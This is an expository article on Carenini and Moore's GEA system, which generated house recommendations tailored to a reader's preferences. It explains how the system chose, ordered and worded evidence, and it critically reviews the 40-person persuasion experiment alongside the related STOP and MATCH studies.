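# Carenini and Moore's system for tailored evaluative arguments and its test of persuasion (2006)

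## What Carenini and Moore set out to do

The Generator of Evaluative Arguments (GEA) is a computer program that writes a short English text arguing that a house is a good choice for a particular person. Giuseppe Carenini developed it with Johanna Moore during his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh, which he finished in 2000. GEA uses a numerical model of what the reader wants in a house to choose what to mention, in what order and in which words. Carenini and Moore showed these texts to people who were picking their favourite houses from a set on a computer screen, and measured how much they liked the house that the text recommended. Carenini and Moore (2006) reported the results in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Conciseness significantly affected how well an argument worked, but the experiment "only marginally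 confirmed" that fitting the argument to the reader helped.

### Arguments about what is good

GEA belongs to natural language generation (NLG), the branch of computing that builds programs to turn data into ordinary prose. Carenini explained in *GEA* (2001) that such programs usually worked in two stages. They first selected and ordered facts, then found words and sentences to express them. For instance, one of the houses in GEA's data is 1.8 miles from the park, and GEA described it to one reader as "somewhat far from the park". Programmers wrote the rules for both stages by hand.

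Carenini and Moore defined an argument as a deliberate attempt to create, change or reinforce someone's beliefs or attitudes. In *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments* (2000), they took a belief to be an assessment that something is or is not the case, and an attitude to be a tendency to like or dislike something. People use factual and causal arguments to influence beliefs, for example by arguing that a house has a damp cellar, and evaluative arguments to influence attitudes, for example by arguing that the house would suit you.

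Carenini and Moore take their examples from everyday advice. A doctor recommends the best treatment for a particular patient, a sales assistant compares two similar products for a customer, and an estate agent (in their case a piece of software) argues that one house is better than another. The facts alone don't decide these cases, because two people can agree on every detail of a house and still disagree about whether to want it. Carenini and Moore were therefore interested in tailoring, which means fitting the content, order and wording of an argument to one person. The strategy paper gives the example of a game whose risk is a reason to like it only for a reader who enjoys risk.

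How far should such an argument push? Carenini took this up only later, and Carenini, in *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments* (2004), distinguished four situations:

- An advertiser wants the audience's liking to rise as far as it will go.
- A salesperson wants it to rise too, but not so far that the customer ends up disappointed.
- A doctor helping a patient choose a treatment should bring the patient's attitude to the level that the patient's own preferences support, though a slight boost afterwards may help the patient stick to the treatment.
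- A pure adviser should aim for that level and nothing above it.

Carenini admitted that this classification was informal and based on intuition, but it does expose a tension in the original project. In the strategy paper, he and Moore designed GEA to write "honest and balanced arguments", which, like a good adviser, rate a house exactly as highly as the reader's preferences predict. But their experiment judged the arguments as an advertiser would: the more readers liked the house, the more successful the argument.

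### What earlier programs lacked

Carenini and Moore took their rules from writing on argumentation, including a student textbook, *For Argument's Sake*. The advice is to consider the audience's dispositions, arrange the evidence by its strength, and leave out whatever is weak. A human writer can follow this by feel, but a program needs a way to compute how strong a piece of evidence is for a given reader. In the strategy paper, Carenini and Moore reviewed existing programs largely with that requirement in mind.

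Morik's 1989 system tailored its assessments of hotel rooms to the guest, but it graded evidence only in words, from "very important" to "not important". Such grades are hard to add up, because it is unclear how many "somewhat important" points equal one "important" point. Elhadad's work, published from 1992, covered the whole process from choosing content to choosing words. It was best on language, but it offered no measure of how strong a piece of evidence was. Elzer, Chu-Carroll and Carberry (1994) studied dialogues in which a program and a user plan something together. They converted their verbal grades into numbers when they had to weigh preferences against each other, but they treated a preference as a flat list of attributes, whereas Carenini and Moore wanted a hierarchy. They also assumed that a single turn could not contain both pros and cons.

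Klein's 1994 work came closest. Klein wrote programs that explained why one of two options was better. He also devised a formula for how compelling each reason was and a cut-off for which reasons were worth mentioning. GEA uses adapted versions of the formula and the cut-off. But Klein did not draw on argumentation theory, and Carenini and Moore write in *Tailoring Evaluative Arguments to User's Preferences* (1999) that his work with Shortliffe did not deal with linguistic questions at all. Carenini and Moore's plan in 1999 was in effect to combine Klein's method for choosing content with Elhadad's for choosing words.

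These judgements of rival systems all come from people proposing their own, and it is fair to read them with that in mind, though the technical differences are specific enough to check. A separate criticism, that nobody had tested these programs on readers, mattered most for GEA's later reputation.

### How far the claim to priority holds

Carenini and Moore (2001) wrote in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument Effectiveness* that "none of the proposed approaches has been empirically evaluated". They said it was therefore unclear whether tailoring an evaluative argument made it more effective, or by how much.

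Carenini had been more careful a year earlier. In *A Task-based Framework to Evaluate Evaluative Arguments* (2000), he wrote that researchers had paid little attention to evaluating such systems "with the exception of" Chu-Carroll and Carberry (1998), who had asked a panel of human judges to score their program's output. Carenini thought that method unsuitable for GEA because judges must understand a program's input before they can score its output, and GEA's input was a house with many features plus an elaborate model of somebody else's preferences. He preferred to give people a realistic task and measure how the text affected their choices and attitudes. The flat claim of 2001 is therefore too strong if a panel of judges counts as empirical evaluation, but it holds up much better if the evaluation has to show an effect on the person being addressed.

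Tests of other kinds of generated text were already fairly common. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness* (2000), Carenini and Moore listed evaluations of programs that described objects, summarised figures and explained plans. They also listed a 1998 evaluation by McConachy, Korb and colleagues of a program that wrote concise causal arguments. Computer-written arguments had therefore already been tested, and GEA's novelty was limited to evaluative ones.

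The claim is weaker still outside NLG. By 1994, health researchers were using computers to tailor letters to individual smokers. The letters in *The effects of computer-tailored smoking cessation messages* (1994) discussed the benefits each smoker saw in quitting, such as better health or saved money, and barriers such as fear of gaining weight. These letters were evaluative arguments, though they weren't called that. In *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) cited two North American studies of computer-generated personal letters. Both studies had positive findings, but Lennox and colleagues noted that they were small and relied on smokers' own reports of having quit.

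Carenini and Moore seem to have been the first in NLG to measure, on readers, whether tailoring made a computer-written evaluative argument more effective. A rival team, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, gave them similar credit in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (2001). They wrote that Carenini and Moore "probably came closest" to a controlled comparison between using an NLG program and doing without one, since one group in their experiment saw the data on the houses but no argument.

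### The STOP trial

Reiter's team at the University of Aberdeen had a program called STOP, which wrote letters urging people to give up smoking. In their trial of it, they studied the same question about tailoring as Carenini and Moore, in the same years and on a far larger scale.

The team identified 7,427 patients in the records of six general practices in Aberdeen, and 2,553 smokers agreed to take part. Each filled in a four-page questionnaire about their smoking habits, their intentions, and what they liked and disliked about smoking. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a four-page letter that STOP had composed from the smoker's answers. Another received a standard letter, which the team made by running STOP on a blank questionnaire and editing the output by hand. The rest received only a thank-you note. The standard letter resembles the control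 text in GEA's experiment, which GEA wrote for an imaginary average user who cares equally about every aspect of a house. In both studies, the same program produced the tailored and untailored texts, which makes it easier to attribute any difference to the tailoring.

Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The team asked them for saliva samples to test for traces of nicotine, and confirmed that 89 had stopped.

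| Group | Smokers | Confirmed quitters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| Standard letter | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| No letter | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The tailored letter did slightly worse than the standard one on the raw count. This may be partly because the tailored group happened to include more heavy smokers. After the researchers adjusted for this, a difference in the same direction remained, but it was not statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a small benefit. Lennox and colleagues planned it assuming that 8% of the control group would quit, but only about a third of that proportion did. A rough calculation from the counts in the table gives a 95% range for the tailored letter's effect, relative to the standard letter, from about 2.7 percentage points worse to 1 point better.

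Tailoring did do better on some softer measures. Recipients of the tailored letter were more likely to remember it (64% against 46%) and to have kept it (29% against 19%), though they did not find it more useful or relevant. Among heavy smokers who did not quit, those who received a tailored letter were more likely than those who received no letter to have moved closer to trying to quit.

Reiter and colleagues considered four explanations for why the tailoring failed and could not choose between them. The content of a letter may matter much less than the fact that the recipient's doctor wrote at all. Tailoring may need far more knowledge than a multiple-choice form can supply; in a pilot study, one mother had traced her relapse to the stress of a child's tantrum, which no tick-box would have recorded. The team may have tailored badly. Or the letters may have helped some groups that were too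 small for the trial to detect the effect.

The third explanation has some merit. STOP sorted smokers by their "stage of change", meaning how soon they intended to quit, and included practical tips on stopping in only about a third of the tailored letters. Every standard letter had such tips, and readers' most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they lacked them. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based interventions* (2003) later concluded that advice fitted to a smoker's stage worked no better than other advice or no intervention. STOP may have fitted its letters to the wrong feature of the reader. GEA worked from what people had said they wanted in a house, which bears much more directly on whether they will like one.

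Readers in the two studies also had to do very different things. Few people manage to give up cigarettes for months, so the Aberdeen team needed thousands of participants, 20 months and about £75,000. Carenini and Moore's readers had to rate a house shortly after seeing the argument, and the program had designed that house to appeal to them. Tailoring could easily affect such a rating without changing a habit as stubborn as smoking. STOP therefore gives more reason to avoid generalising from GEA's result than to reject it.

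In *Lessons from a failure*, Reiter, Robertson and Osman (2003) used the episode to argue that the AI community should think harder about reporting negative results, which few AI papers reported.

### One experiment, several publications

Carenini and Moore's own verdict became more modest over time. In their short 1999 paper, they set out the framework with a sample argument and left testing as future work. In June 2000 they presented the argument strategy at a conference in Mitzpe Ramon, Israel, where Carenini also presented the evaluation framework. He was then running an experiment with 40 people in four groups of ten. One group got no argument, and the other three got a concise tailored argument, a longer tailored argument, and a concise untailored argument, respectively.

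The conciseness paper of 2000 and the tailoring paper of 2001 report results from the same experiment, though a reader who meets them separately could take them for independent studies. Each covers three of the experiment's four groups, so each has 30 participants. Both include the group with no argument and the group with the concise tailored argument. In *An Experiment to Evaluate Aspects of GEA*, Carenini listed both papers as reports of the one experiment in his thesis, and his 2004 reanalysis shows all four groups side by side.

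In the abstract of the thesis *Generating and Evaluating Evaluative Arguments*, Carenini (2000) wrote that the experiment had confirmed the assumptions about both tailoring and conciseness. The 2001 paper on tailoring also described the tailored arguments as "significantly better". By 2006, the finding on tailoring was only marginal. The abstract of the 2006 journal article describes a single experiment on the same two hypotheses, in wording close to that of the thesis, so the article appears to rest on data that Carenini collected around 2000.

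In the same abstract, he and Moore added that independent tests by other researchers had since provided further support for tailoring. They did not name the tests there. A likely candidate is a 2002 experiment by Stent, Walker, Whittaker and Maloor on MATCH, an AT&T dialogue system. In *A Generator of Evaluative Arguments (GEA)*, Carenini listed MATCH among the projects that extended his approach.

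## How the program turned preferences into an argument

GEA takes a description of a house, a numerical model of the reader's preferences, and a target for how favourable the argument should be. A text planner selects and orders facts about the house. A microplanner then chooses words and groups the facts into sentences, and an off-the-shelf grammar of English produces the final text. Carenini illustrated the process with a reader he called User A and House 2-33, a Victorian house with a river view.

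### The preference model

Readers first filled in a web questionnaire that followed a decision-theory method Edwards and Barron published in 1994. The answers supplied the numbers for an additive multiattribute value function (AMVF), a model that rates a thing by rating its attributes and adding up the results.

The model is built around a tree. The value of the whole house is at the top and divides into location, quality and amenities, which divide again. Decision theorists call each aspect an objective. The branches end in 14 facts that someone could look up, such as the size of the garden or the distance to the shops. Every objective has a weight, which is its importance relative to the others under the same parent, and the weights under one parent add up to 1. For User A, location has a weight of 0.65, quality 0.25 and amenities 0.10.

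The model also has a component value function, which gives each possible fact a score from 0, for the reader's least preferred option, to 1, for the most preferred. For User A, a modern house scores 1, a Victorian one 0.5 and an art deco one 0. A view of the river scores 1 and a view of other houses 0. Scores for distance fall as the distance increases. A house 1 mile from the park scores 1 − 1/3.2 = 0.69, and House 2-33, at 1.8 miles, scores 0.44.

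The predicted value of a house *e* is then a weighted sum:

v(e) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a fact about the house, vᵢ is the function that scores it, and wᵢ is its weight in the house's total score. GEA finds wᵢ by multiplying the weights along the path from the top of the tree. For instance, the quality of the view has a weight of 0.33 within quality, and quality has a weight of 0.25 within the house, so the quality of the view counts for about 0.08 of the total.

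GEA can apply the same sum to a single branch. This is how it rates the quality of House 2-33 for User A:

| Objective | House 2-33 | Weight | Value to User A | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of view | excellent | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Appearance | good | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Object of view | river | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Architectural style | Victorian | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The total for quality is 0.825, which Carenini gives as 0.82. The location and the house as a whole each score 0.6. Location and quality account for almost all of the house's score (0.65 × 0.6 plus 0.25 × 0.82), so the amenities, which include a porch but no garden or deck, must add next to nothing.

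Adding up the parts works only if the value of one feature does not depend on another. Someone might care about a garden only when there is no park nearby, but GEA's tree cannot link the two features, though it contains both. To limit this problem, Carenini and Moore picked objectives that seemed unlikely to interact. They also relied on evidence that additive models describe most people's preferences reasonably well when the facts are certain, as they were in this task, where a house might be listed as 0.7 miles from the shops. A buyer worried that a neighbourhood might decline would need a different model.

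### Choosing what to mention

The formula that Carenini and Moore adapted from Klein measures the strength of an objective as evidence about its parent. They called this strength s-compellingness:

strength = w × max(v, 1 − v)

The weight *w* is included because important objectives make better evidence. The other factor is high when the reader either strongly likes or strongly dislikes a fact, since either can decide the matter. House 2-33 stands on a busy street, and its traffic has a value of only 0.14 to User A. The factor for traffic is therefore 0.86, which makes it strong evidence against the location. When the value is 0.5 or more, the strength is weight times value, so the last column of the table above also gives the strengths of the four quality objectives.

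Oddly, the factor in the formula never falls below 0.5, so a fact that leaves the reader indifferent still gets half its weight. If User A had been indifferent to the appearance of House 2-33, its strength would have been 0.20, well above the 0.12 for the river view, even though that is User A's favourite kind of view. The formula measures both how much an objective could matter and how much the reader cares about the particular fact.

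GEA then compares each objective with its siblings, the other objectives under the same parent. It mentions an objective only if

strength > mean + k × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the siblings' strengths, and *k* is a constant that the operator sets. Raising *k* raises the bar and shortens the argument. At *k* = 0 only evidence of above-average strength gets in. In the trial runs, *k* = −0.3 let through about 10 of 19 pieces of evidence on average and *k* = −1 about 16, and these became the concise and verbose settings in the experiment.

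Carenini does not say which *k* produced the argument about House 2-33, but the published numbers allow a partial reconstruction. The four quality objectives have strengths of 0.33, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.075, with a mean of 0.206 and a standard deviation of 0.110.

| Setting | Bar | Objectives that pass |
|---|---|---|
| k = −0.3 | 0.173 | quality of view, appearance |
| k = −1 | 0.096 | quality of view, appearance, object of view |

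The printed argument mentions the excellent view and the beautiful appearance but neither the river nor the Victorian style, which fits *k* = −0.3 and rules out *k* = −1. At the top of the tree, the strengths are 0.39 for location, about 0.21 for quality and a little under 0.10 for amenities, and the argument covers only location and quality. Any *k* between roughly −0.75 and −0.25 would produce both selections, so the program probably used the concise setting, −0.3.

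Because the threshold depends on an objective's siblings in the tree, GEA can drop one fact and keep another that matters less to the house overall but has weaker siblings. With a negative *k*, the strongest objective in a group always passes, however little any of them matters. GEA therefore always has some evidence for each claim it argues for in detail, unless the strongest evidence points the other way.

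### Putting the evidence in order

The target determines which facts count as support. If the argument is meant to be favourable, objectives with a value above 0.5 support it and the rest oppose it. The planner then applies Carenini and Moore's ordering rules:

- The main claim comes first, because readers follow the reasoning more easily when they know where it is going. Writers sometimes hold back a claim that the reader will find objectionable, but GEA has no need to, for reasons that come up below.
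- The strongest supporting evidence opens the case, to win at least provisional agreement, and the second strongest closes it, to leave a good final impression. Four supporting facts ranked by strength would appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 2.
- GEA briefly acknowledges counterarguments that pass the bar, since this makes the writer seem reasonable, but does not try to refute them. If there are several, the strong ones go in the middle and the weak ones at either end.
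- Opposing evidence comes before supporting evidence if the reader already knows about it, and after it otherwise. The preference model has no record of what the reader knows, so GEA has to store this separately.

The rule about how to open and close an argument was a compromise. Writers on persuasion had long disagreed about whether to start with the best point or build up to it, and the textbook Carenini and Moore followed recommended a little of both.

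GEA argues for each supporting point as it does for the whole house, using evidence from one level further down the tree. It states opposing points without arguing for them. For User A, GEA supports its claim about the house with location and then quality. It supports the claim about location with the neighbourhood and the distances to work and to the shops, conceding only traffic, and the claim about quality with the view and the appearance. Because quality has only two supporting points, the rule about saving a strong one for the end makes no visible difference there.

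The planner handled only objectives less than three levels down the tree, so it could not include the crime rate, which falls under neighbourhood, which in turn falls under location. The argument does call the neighbourhood "safe", but only because a later step added crime back by what Carenini called "ad hoc" means. He expected larger trees to need new techniques to keep the text coherent.

### From plan to English

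At this stage the argument is a tree of statements such as "the location of House 2-33 has a value of 0.6 for User A". The microplanner looks up a phrase for each one, first by objective and then by value. These are the adjectives for location:

| Value of the location | Adjective |
|---|---|
| above 0.8 | excellent |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | convenient |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | reasonable |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | average |
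| 0.2 to 0.35 | bad |
| below 0.2 | terrible |

User A therefore reads that the house has a "reasonable location". Other objectives have their own phrases and apparently their own cut-offs, since GEA calls a quality score of 0.82 "good" but would call a location with that score "excellent". Carenini set the boundaries by "reasonable estimates" because linguistic theory offered nothing more precise. These boundaries are a weakness in an otherwise exact procedure. Locations scoring 0.51 and 0.64 get the same word, while one scoring 0.66 gets a different word, and Carenini did not report checking whether readers understood the words to mean the values they represented.

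The whole argument for User A, in the order in which the facts appear, is as follows:

| Objective | Fact about House 2-33 | Value to User A | GEA's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | | 0.60 | "interesting" |
| Location | | 0.60 | "reasonable" |
| Neighbourhood | Eastend, crime 2 out of 10 | 0.79 | "safe" |
| Street traffic | 1 out of 7 | 0.14 | "intense" |
| Distance to work | 3.1 miles | 0.56 | "reasonably close" |
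| Distance to shops | 0.7 miles | 0.84 | "easy access" |
| Quality | | 0.82 | "good" |
| Quality of view | excellent | 1 | "excellent" |
| Appearance | good | 0.75 | "beautiful" |

The microplanner also combines facts into single sentences. To keep the argument coherent, it normally combines only facts that support or oppose the same claim. GEA makes an exception for location and neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is evidence for the location, but GEA puts both in one sentence about a reasonable location in the safe Eastend neighbourhood. As a side effect, the reader sees one favourable fact about the location before the concession about traffic, although the plan puts the concession first.

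GEA then uses a decision tree to choose cue phrases, which show how one statement relates to another. The choice depends on whether a statement is evidence or a concession and where it sits in the argument. For User A, GEA puts "In fact" before the location, "Even though" before the traffic and "Furthermore" before the quality.

GEA chooses pronouns by a rule that Carenini based on centering theory, an account of how writers keep a text focused on one thing. Within a segment of the argument, GEA calls the house "it" after the first mention. At the start of a new segment, it uses "it" only if a cue phrase marks the break and the previous sentence did not use a pronoun for the house. The sentence on location can begin "In fact, it has" because the opening sentence named the house. The sentence on quality also has a cue phrase, but the previous sentence already used "it", so GEA repeats the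 name.

These final steps matter more to the reader than their position suggests. Carenini built GEA so that an experimenter could switch them off, and he printed a sample produced without them, about another house, House 3-17. It has 16 short sentences, and 15 of them name the house. He expected such a text to persuade no one. But he did not test fluency in the experiment, because he thought the benefits of tailoring and conciseness were harder to prove and therefore more interesting.

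### The same house for another reader

Carenini and Moore also printed GEA's argument about House 2-33 for User B, whose priorities are different: quality has a weight of 0.54, location 0.37 and amenities 0.09. User B also likes Victorian houses best, so the house's style scores 1 instead of 0.5.

Both arguments open by calling the house "interesting". User B's argument then turns to the quality, which GEA now calls "excellent", and mentions the Victorian style without evaluating it. The location comes next and is again "reasonable", but GEA concedes the distance to the park as well as the traffic. Both users score that distance the same, slightly below the midpoint, but for User A the drawback was not strong enough to mention. User B's argument leaves out the shops.

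Despite these differences, both readers get the same kind of sentences in the same tone, and GEA does not predict whether either would respond better to, say, warmth or statistics. It also works from a short list of house features. If User B wanted a Victorian house because they grew up in one, the questionnaire would record the preference but not the reason, so the argument could not use that reason.

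GEA wrote about only one house at a time, although its strategy for choosing content could also handle comparisons. For a pair of houses, the strength of an objective is its weight times the difference between the two houses' values, so features on which the houses are equal are left out. Carenini left writing such comparisons to future work. He thought GEA would be easy to adapt to another subject, since most of the program did not depend on houses, but someone would still have to supply new preference models and phrases by hand.

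### Honest and balanced arguments

The target is a number from 0 to 1, where Carenini took 0 to mean "terrible" and 1 "excellent". GEA could in principle argue for any target, including 0. For the "honest and balanced" arguments that Carenini and Moore wanted, the target equals the value the reader's model predicts. For House 2-33 and User A that value is 0.6, so GEA argues that the house is fairly good.

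The program was simpler because the target was set equal to the value the reader would be expected to give the house beforehand. Carenini and Moore defined how objectionable a claim is as the gap between these two values, so the gap is always zero and GEA can safely put its claim at the start.

In a footnote, Carenini and Moore wrote that a strategy with a higher target should "boost the evaluation of supporting evidence" and either include only weak counterarguments or hide them all. A strategy meant to make a house look worse would do the reverse. For House 2-33, a version of GEA with a higher target would presumably call the location "convenient" instead of "reasonable" and leave out the traffic. The preference model doesn't prevent this, and a salesperson could use the same numbers that let GEA describe a house fairly to choose which facts to omit.

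Even the honest version is balanced only by GEA's own measure. A value of 0.6 is not far above the midpoint, yet User A's argument gives five favourable facts and one unfavourable one, and does not mention that the house has no garden or deck. GEA has good reason to omit each of these, since User A cares little about amenities. But people respond to the words rather than the weighted sum, and this text could easily leave a reader keener on the house than 0.6 implies. Carenini later checked this possibility against the experimental data.

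## How the persuasion test was run and what it found

Carenini and Moore tested GEA's arguments on 40 people in four groups of ten. The abstract of the 2006 article gives the conclusions without figures, so the numbers below come from Carenini and Moore's papers on the same experiment, published between 2000 and 2004.

### The task

Participants first filled in three web questionnaires. One supplied the preference model. The other two measured how much participants liked to argue and how much they enjoyed thinking hard, because psychologists had suggested that such traits make some people harder to persuade. Carenini then assigned people to the groups at random, partly to even out differences in intelligence and self-esteem.

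Each participant explored a set of houses using a map and charts, picked four favourites and ranked them in a "Hot List". The software used this list to refine its model of the participant's preferences, then created a new house that the model predicted the participant would like. The participant could add the new house to the Hot List, go on exploring, or ignore it. Carenini noted that only two people failed to complete the task.

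One group got only a notice that the new house had come on the market. The other three groups each got a different argument from GEA: a tailored, concise one (about 10 pieces of evidence), a tailored, verbose one (about 16), and a concise one written for an imaginary average reader.

Carenini and Moore chose the concise setting by an educated guess that a good argument would contain slightly more than half of the evidence. They tried values of k, the constant that controls length, on eight pilot participants' models until one produced arguments with that much evidence.

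Two arguments that Carenini printed about House 3-17 illustrate what tailoring changed. The tailored one opens with the quality of the house and calls the location "convenient". The longer, untailored one opens with the location, calls it only "reasonable", and goes on to the garden, porch and deck.

Everyone also saw all the facts about the new house in the charts, so the arguments could change what people noticed and how they judged the house, but added no facts that weren't in the charts. The software fitted the new house to the participant in every group, so even the untailored argument described a house that its reader was likely to want. This probably made it harder for tailoring to show a benefit.

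Carenini and Moore expected the tailored concise argument to beat both other arguments. They expected a smaller advantage over the bare notice, because people who had no argument to read might explore for longer and make a better-informed choice.

### Scoring how much people liked the house

At the end, participants rated the houses by marking one of nine spaces between "bad choice" and "good choice". To calculate a satisfaction z-score, Carenini and Moore subtracted the average rating of the Hot List from the rating of the new house, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the Hot List ratings.

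In their worked example, the participant has added the new house to the list. The four ratings are 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the new house has one of the 7s. The average is 6.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.09, so the z-score is (7 − 6.75) / 1.09, or about 0.2.

The z-score makes a generous rater comparable with a harsh one, but it loses some information. Ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 1, with a 3 for the new house, also give 0.2, although this participant doesn't seem to like any of the houses much. The z-score can also hide how strong a preference is. One person might give the new house 9 and the other three houses 8, while a second person gives it 9 and the others 3. Both z-scores are 1.7, the highest possible for a house on the list, although the first person prefers the new house by only one space and the second by six.

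The experiment also could not measure how any one person's attitude changed, because nobody rated the new house before reading about it. The group without an argument had to serve as the baseline.

It is unclear when Carenini and Moore chose the z-score as their main measure. The list of measures that Carenini published while the experiment was running includes the ratings but not this way of combining them. In later papers, he and Moore reasonably justified the z-score as a more precise version of two simpler measures: whether people adopted the new house and where they ranked it. But if they chose it after seeing the data, the p-values below are somewhat too low, because they do not account for the other measures they could have chosen.

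### The results

| Group | Average z-score | p-value against tailored concise |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored concise | 0.88 | |
| Non-tailored concise | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| No argument | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Tailored verbose | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the texts had no effect. By the usual 5% standard, the tailored concise argument did significantly better than all three alternatives. The other three groups, which got an untailored argument, a long argument or a bare notice, did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the tailored and untailored arguments was 0.55, or about 0.6 of a space on the nine-space scale if people's ratings were typically as spread out as those in the worked example.

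No other measure showed a significant difference. The other measures included whether people adopted the new house, the closest the experiment came to measuring behaviour, and how confident they were that they had chosen well. But with ten people per group, a yes-or-no measure like adoption can detect only very large effects. Even if nine people in one group and five in another had adopted the house, the p-value would have been about 0.14.

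After the new house appeared, people given no argument explored for an average of 3 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 3:37 for those given the untailored argument and 2:44 for those given the tailored one. Carenini and Moore thought it notable that the tailored argument did better even though the group without an argument explored longer. But the extra exploring could just as well have lowered the new house's relative score, if people found better houses and put them on the Hot List.

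One reported p-value looks odd. Carenini and Moore give 0.31 both for the 0.20 gap between no argument and the verbose argument and for the 0.08 gap between no argument and the untailored one. The smaller gap should have a much higher p-value, unless scores varied far more in the verbose group than in the others. They published no standard deviations, so readers can't check this from the papers.

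### Why the verdict on tailoring changed

Carenini still reported the result on tailoring as significant in 2004. In 2006, he and Moore called it marginal, while the result on conciseness remained significant. Lecture slides on GEA by Horacek (2013), in *An Advanced System*, likewise report that the tailored concise argument was significantly better than the verbose one and "marginally better" than the untailored one.

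A likely reason for the change is that Carenini and Moore applied a stricter test. Someone who makes several comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, runs a higher risk of at least one false alarm overall. For three independent comparisons it is 14%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons:

| Tailored concise against | Reported p | Corrected for the two hypotheses | Corrected for all three comparisons |
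|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored verbose | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| No argument | 0.03 | | 0.09 |
| Non-tailored concise | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Correcting for the two main hypotheses leads to the same conclusions as the 2006 paper. The p-value for conciseness stays below 5%, and the p-value for tailoring ends up just above it. Correcting for all three comparisons would leave no significant results.

The references of the 2006 article include *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, which suggests that Carenini and Moore made such a correction. The method in that paper is a little less severe than Bonferroni's because it accounts for every comparison involving the same group. This is an inference from the article's abstract and references. Another possibility is that the original tests were one-sided, meaning that they counted only differences in the predicted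 direction, and that Carenini and Moore later switched to two-sided tests. The earlier papers do not specify which kind was used, but such a switch would double the p-values, again giving 0.04 for conciseness and 0.08 for tailoring.

The later verdict is the better one. If the original p-value of 0.04 came from a standard two-sided test, the 95% range for the benefit of tailoring runs from about 0.03 to 1.07, or from almost no effect to about twice the observed effect. If the test was one-sided, the range includes zero.

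When groups are small, the differences that reach significance also tend to be larger than the true effect. With ten people per group, a difference must be nearly one standard deviation of the scores within a group to be significant. A true effect half that size, which psychologists would usually call medium, would reach significance less than one time in five, and when it did, the measured effect would be about twice the true one.

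The three significant results also depend on the same ten people, who read the tailored concise argument. If they happened to be easy to please, all three comparisons would have favoured that argument.

### Did the argument oversell the house?

The z-score measures an argument's success by an advertiser's standard. In 2004 Carenini reanalyzed the data to compare the four groups by an adviser's standard, under which people should like a house only as much as their own preferences support. He used each participant's preference model to predict how the new house should score against the Hot List, then compared the prediction with the z-score from the participant's own ratings.

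| Group | Actual z-score | Predicted z-score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored concise | 0.88 | 0.64 | +0.24 | 0.14 |
| Non-tailored concise | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.14 |
| No argument | 0.25 | 0.51 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Tailored verbose | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.49 | 0.08 |

(Carenini's own table has 0.28 as the actual score for the untailored argument, but a figure in the same paper has 0.33, as does the 2001 paper. Only 0.33 fits the printed difference of −0.22, so 0.28 is probably a slip.)

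Taken at face value, the results suggest that the most persuasive argument oversold the house and the verbose one undersold it. But none of the differences is significant at the 5% level, and Carenini called his interpretation tentative. He suggested that an argument of intermediate length might bring people's liking to the right level, and planned further experiments to test this.

The prediction is a questionable baseline, however, because the software designed the new house to score well on the preference model. Where the model was wrong about a person, it was therefore more likely to overrate the house than to underrate it. The group given no argument liked the house less than predicted, which fits this explanation. If the predictions were too high in every group, the tailored concise argument oversold the house by more than 0.24.

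The reanalysis also shows that, from the start, the new houses suited people in the tailored concise group slightly better than those in the untailored group (0.64 versus 0.56, according to the models). Adjusting for this would reduce the benefit of tailoring from 0.55 to about 0.47.

### The restaurant experiments

Carenini and Moore mentioned in 2006 that independent tests supported tailoring. These were probably the tests of MATCH, a system that recommended and compared restaurants in New York. Stent, Walker and colleagues (2002) reported in *User-tailored generation for spoken dialogue* that a model of the user's preferences was useful for these tasks. Walker, Whittaker and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller account in *Generation and evaluation of user tailored responses in multimodal dialogue*.

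MATCH used the same kind of additive preference model as GEA, with six attributes such as food quality, cost and neighbourhood. Sixteen volunteers followed four scripted conversations in which somebody else asked the system about restaurants. At each step they saw two responses, one based on their own preference model and one based on a randomly chosen other participant's. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a response was easy to understand and gave exactly the information they wanted. They did this twice, first reading the responses and then hearing them in a synthetic voice.

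People gave higher ratings to the responses based on their own preferences (one-sided p < 0.05). The two-sided p-value is about 0.08 (t(383) = 1.76), so this result is no stronger evidence than the one for GEA. The test also assumes that the 384 pairs of ratings were independent, but they came from only 16 people, who each rated the same responses in two forms. The result was stronger (p < 0.02) when Walker and colleagues excluded the 9% of ratings where the two preference models were nearly alike.

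Participants also rated how confident they were that they would like to go to the restaurants described, a measure closer to Carenini and Moore's, and again the responses based on their own preferences scored higher. But MATCH used the preference model to choose the restaurants as well as the facts about them. Asked for a Japanese restaurant in the East Village, it recommended Bond Street to one user, who cared most about food quality, and Komodo to another, who cared more about the type of food and the price. Users might well prefer a response that named a better restaurant for them, however it was worded. GEA's experiment isolated the effect of the argument, because the software fitted the house to the reader in every group and varied only the argument.

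The MATCH experiment therefore supports using preference models to give advice, but it did not measure persuasion, because no participant made a choice that a response could have changed. It was also not entirely independent, since Moore co-authored the 2004 paper, though not the 2002 one.

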